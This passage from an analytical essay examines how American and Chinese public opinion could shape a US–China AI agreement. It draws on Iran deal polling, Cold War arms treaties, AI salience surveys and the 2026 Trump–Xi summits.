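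Gilens and Page then examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. Northwestern University's *Corporations, interest groups have outsized impact on policy* (2014) reports their conclusion that affluent citizens and organised interests had substantial influence, while average citizens' preferences had no discernible independent effect. The preferences of average and affluent citizens had a correlation of 0.78, so average citizens still often got what they wanted because affluent citizens wanted it too. On an AI agreement, the business leaders would include chipmakers and AI companies, whose interests differ. A mutual slowdown could relieve an AI company worried about Chinese competitors but reduce a chipmaker's sales.

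All these studies rely on correlations, which make it hard to tell whether leaders are following the public or persuading it. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo avoided this problem in a 2020 study by running an experiment on members of Israel's parliament. They described a hypothetical military crisis and randomly varied what they told the politicians about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it, and they expected serious consequences for defying the public. In separate experiments, Israeli and American citizens choosing between parties or candidates gave security policy about as much weight as economic policy.

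This experiment is the best evidence that public opinion can cause foreign policy decisions. But it concerned military force, one of the most prominent foreign policy issues, and the politicians in it knew exactly what the public wanted.

Politicians have to guess what the public thinks, and they often guess wrong. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues. State legislative politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative positions, Republicans most of all. Duck of Minerva's *Why do opinion leaders misjudge public attitudes* (2019) describes a 2018 survey of 588 foreign policy opinion leaders, who also misjudged the public's views on engagement with the world, trade, immigration and military intervention. They underestimated public support for intervention.

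None of these surveys asked politicians to estimate support for an AI agreement. A senator who overestimated constituents' hostility to China might oppose a deal they would have tolerated. Publishing good polls could correct that mistake, making an agreement more feasible even if voters' opinions stayed the same.

### One Iran deal, two sets of polls

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors. In return, the United States, China, Russia and three European powers agreed to lift sanctions. Within days, telephone polls of random samples of adults found both a majority for the deal and a plurality against it.

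| Poll | What the question mentioned | For | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post and ABC News, July 16–19 (about 1,000 adults) | Lifting sanctions in exchange for Iran not producing nuclear weapons, with inspections and a return of sanctions if Iran cheated | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| Pew, July 14–20 (about 2,000 adults) | The agreement on Iran's nuclear programme between Iran, the United States and other nations | 33% | 45% | 22% |
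| Pew, September 3–7 (about 1,000 adults) | The same | 21% | 49% | 30% |

The 23-point gap between the two July polls is far too large to be chance. The Post and ABC described a bargain that sounded sensible and included penalties for cheating. They left out what critics disliked most, such as the expiry dates on some limits and the money Iran would recover. Pew told respondents almost nothing except the names of the parties, so they had to rely on what they had already heard.

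Even in the favourable Post and ABC poll, 64% of respondents weren't confident that the deal would stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. At least 20% must therefore have supported an agreement they thought might fail.

Pew's question was closer to how most voters heard about the deal, as something President Barack Obama had done and Republicans were attacking. Between July and September, approval fell by 12 points but disapproval rose by only four, so many of the people who stopped approving seem to have become unsure. In September, 42% of Democrats approved, compared with 6% of Republicans.

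Congress split along the same lines. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal. In the Senate, 42 Democrats blocked a resolution of disapproval, which got 58 of the 60 votes it needed to reach a final vote. No Republican in either chamber backed the deal. It took effect anyway because Obama had not submitted it as a treaty, which two-thirds of the senators voting would have had to approve.

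That choice also made the deal easy to leave. Trump withdrew in May 2018, days after a CNN poll found 63% of Americans opposed to withdrawing and 29% in favour. When the deal began, more Americans opposed it than supported it in Pew's polling, so national opinion predicted neither the deal's adoption nor the US withdrawal. Opinion within each president's own party was a better predictor. Democratic senators could vote for the deal in 2015 because more of their voters approved than disapproved, and Trump had promised Republican voters that he would end or renegotiate it.

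Describing an agreement's terms can make it less popular. In late 2025 YouGov asked Americans about Trump's plan to end the war in Ukraine. Re: Russia (2025), an online publication about Russian affairs, reports that support among Republicans fell from 57% to 38% once they learned the details. Among all respondents, net support fell from -10 to -17 points. This was probably the same poll that Montgomery and Bialik (2025) describe in *Trump approval slump persists, economic worries grow, Trump's Ukraine plan*, which had a sample of 1,628 adult citizens from an opt-in panel. The unnamed terms of an AI agreement could reassure people, as Iran's inspections did, or reduce support, as the details of the Ukraine plan did.

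### Agreements with a country nobody trusted

American opinion on arms control with the Soviet Union resembled today's opinion on China. Large majorities supported limits, and most people doubted that Moscow would respect them. Two treaties with this kind of backing had opposite outcomes.

Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which capped each side's long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. Polls had found big majorities in favour of a general agreement to limit nuclear weapons, but polls about this treaty found far less support, and that support fell during the Senate debate that year. Ratification was already in doubt when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Both governments largely kept to its limits without ratification, but this depended on each new president's willingness to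 continue, and President Ronald Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

Reagan had more success with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and four of the five opponents were Republicans. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

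Distrust of Moscow was common in both periods, so it can't explain why the INF Treaty was ratified and SALT II wasn't. The INF Treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's missile sites, while SALT II relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. Reagan also had a reputation as a hard-liner and negotiated with a reforming Soviet leader, whereas the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan while Carter's treaty was before the Senate. Any of these differences could have been decisive, and two cases aren't enough to show which one was.

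The nuclear freeze, which both superpowers would have observed, is a closer parallel to a mutual slowdown in AI. About seven in ten Americans supported it in the early 1980s, but support collapsed when pollsters added that one side might cheat without being caught. Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984. Many voters who favoured the freeze evidently didn't care enough about it to vote against him.

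### How much AI matters to voters

The same could easily happen with AI. In a July 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, 2% named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% named it as the second-biggest (Puck, *July 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). The cost of living was first or second for 45%.

AI didn't become a leading national issue before the November midterm elections. In a Gallup poll reported at the end of October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). The economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter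 Poll*, 2026). That poll reached about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so its estimates of what voters ranked first are unusually precise.

Yet 71% of registered voters said in late September that they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). This is compatible with Puck's 4%, because the 71% measures which candidates voters would favor if they were otherwise equal, while the 4% roughly measures how many voters would let AI outweigh much else. Four per cent can decide a close race, but only if those voters share a view on AI and the candidates differ on it. A candidate could also support such guardrails while opposing any deal with Beijing.

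Where AI does affect how people vote, the reason may be its drawbacks for their own communities. EconoTimes mentions a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. A member of Congress is likely to hear more from constituents about a data centre than about the wording of an incident channel.

Low salience gives a president more freedom to sign an agreement, because few voters would punish it, but it also means few would reward it or defend it later. Salience could also rise quickly if critics described an AI agreement as a gift of jobs or technology to China, because voters already care about those subjects. Before the September summit, voters had heard a lot about competition with China and very little about specific AI limits that both countries might accept.

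Democrats start with an advantage on the issue. In the Quinnipiac poll, 42% of registered voters thought the Democratic Party would handle AI better and 29% chose the Republicans. That 13-point lead matches the party's lead on the cost of living. But another 29% saw no difference between the parties or had no opinion, the largest such share for any of the seven issues on the list:

| Issue | Democrats better | Republicans better | No difference or no opinion |
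|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Corruption in government | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Cost of living | 49% | 36% | 14% |
| International conflicts | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Immigration | 47% | 44% | 9% |

Many voters apparently don't associate AI with a party yet, and the parties' supporters don't differ much on whether safety or innovation should come first. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 76% put safety ahead of innovation in AI, including 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans. The Iran deal suggests that the two parties' supporters could quickly stop agreeing once an AI agreement had a president's name on it.

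### How the Trump-Xi meetings went down

The three summits of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of public reaction to AI diplomacy with China, though they also covered many other subjects. In the Quinnipiac poll published a few days after Xi's visit to Washington in September, 34% approved of Trump's China policy and 53% disapproved. His overall approval was also 34%, so most people probably judged the policy by what they already thought of him, although fewer disapproved of it than of his foreign policy in general (62%).

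Reactions to the Shenzhen meeting in November are harder to interpret, because Trump met Xi alone and then met Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin together. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports split opinion. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll asked 1,623 citizens a single approval question covering both leaders between November 20 and 23. Someone who welcomed talks with China but objected to Putin could not express both views, so the answers don't measure support for the "minimum guardrails" for AI.

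The same survey is better evidence of how Americans feel about China. In it, 28% called China an enemy, 32% unfriendly, 17% friendly and 4% an ally. In YouGov's May survey, 21% had called it an enemy. The seven-point rise exceeds the margin of error for the difference, about ±5 points, so hostility seems to have grown during six months of summits.

Events outside the meetings may have been responsible. Newsweek's *Poll of the day* (2026) noted that in Shenzhen, Trump declined to raise alleged espionage involving the chipmaker Nvidia, or China's support for Iran and Russia. BigGo Finance reported that the administration had also tightened export restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Trump could evidently talk to Xi about AI without relaxing the chip controls that most voters want to keep.

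The summit most likely made little difference to opinion of Trump in either direction. In another poll from the same four days, the Harris Poll and HarrisX (2026) surveyed 2,150 registered voters from opt-in panels and found 41% approval of his handling of foreign affairs, up from 37% in October. But approval of his handling of the economy rose by five points and of immigration by four, so there's no sign of a boost specific to the summit. YouGov's *Trump approval, summit in China, outages, measles, Grand Theft Auto, Thanksgiving* (2026) reported a new low in his net approval.

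### Would a Republican's deal win different supporters?

Majority support in a poll probably makes an agreement politically possible. Voters often suspect that a president known for being conciliatory would accept a bad deal, and they give a hawk more benefit of the doubt. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans reacted more favourably to a conciliatory policy when it came from a hawkish president. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, as does Richard Nixon's 1972 trip to China, which gave the idea its usual name, "Nixon goes to China".

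Trump has room to persuade Republicans on AI. In the September survey, 40% of them approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. While 73% of Republicans put safety first, only 28% thought Trump did. A joint safety agreement would let him act on his voters' stated priority, and he could present it as a limit on China. In November, 67% of Republicans approved of his foreign policy, according to an Ipsos (2026) survey of 1,705 adults from its probability panel.

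That loyalty has limits. Republican support for the Ukraine plan fell, and most MAGA supporters still wanted to limit China's power after Trump began courting Xi.

Trump would find it much harder to persuade everyone else. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found that presidents tended to move opinion their way only when they were popular, and that television commentators and experts had larger effects. In the Ipsos survey, only 28% of adults, and 4% of Democrats, approved of Trump's foreign policy. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 26% of registered voters approved of his handling of AI. Most voters had already said in an October poll that both his administration and Congress took AI risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

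Democrats are the group most inclined to cooperate with China, but if Trump made a deal, some would have to choose between that preference and their dislike of him. Their leaders could also attack the deal as too soft. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, criticized the September summit in this way in its *Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard* (2026), arguing that Trump had traded lasting leverage for temporary truces and photo opportunities and had won nothing meaningful on AI. A Democratic voter who trusts that judgement could oppose Trump's agreement and still tell a pollster that the two countries should cooperate.

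National support might then hardly change, with new Republican supporters replacing lost Democratic ones, but the political effect could still be large. A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if all senators vote, so it needs support from both parties. An executive agreement avoids that vote, and its main risk is that a later president will abandon it. Republican presidents ended American participation in the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and the SALT II limits, so an agreement negotiated by a Republican might be safer than a more popular one negotiated by a Democrat. To withdraw, a later Republican president would have to repudiate a predecessor from the same party, while a later Democratic president would have voters who like cooperation in principle.

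The modest steps under discussion don't face most of these obstacles. Trump and Xi set up the incident channel without asking the Senate for anything. Public opinion matters more for ambitious agreements, which need legislation, money or access to American companies' systems and give opponents something concrete to object to.

### What opinion can do in China

Chinese leaders don't need to win an election or persuade an independent legislature to ratify an agreement. They also control most of the coverage it would get, and that coverage can move public opinion toward the government's position. Majority support or opposition in a Chinese poll is therefore even weaker evidence of whether Beijing would sign an AI agreement than a comparable American result is of whether Washington would.

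Public opinion can still make some terms harder for China's leaders to accept. The Communist Party presents itself as the defender of China's standing in the world, so an agreement that looked like submission to Washington could embarrass it. The leadership has some control over this pressure. It let students protest in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but it prevented protests in 2001 after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing allows nationalist protests when it wants to show foreign governments that it can't easily back down, and stops them when it wants room to compromise.

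In talks on an AI agreement, Chinese negotiators could cite public anger over unequal terms, and their American counterparts would struggle to tell whether the anger was a real constraint or a bargaining tactic. Ordinary Chinese citizens have much less power to save an agreement. If the leadership ignored limits on AI, citizens who supported the limits would have no opposition party to vote for and might never learn of the violation.
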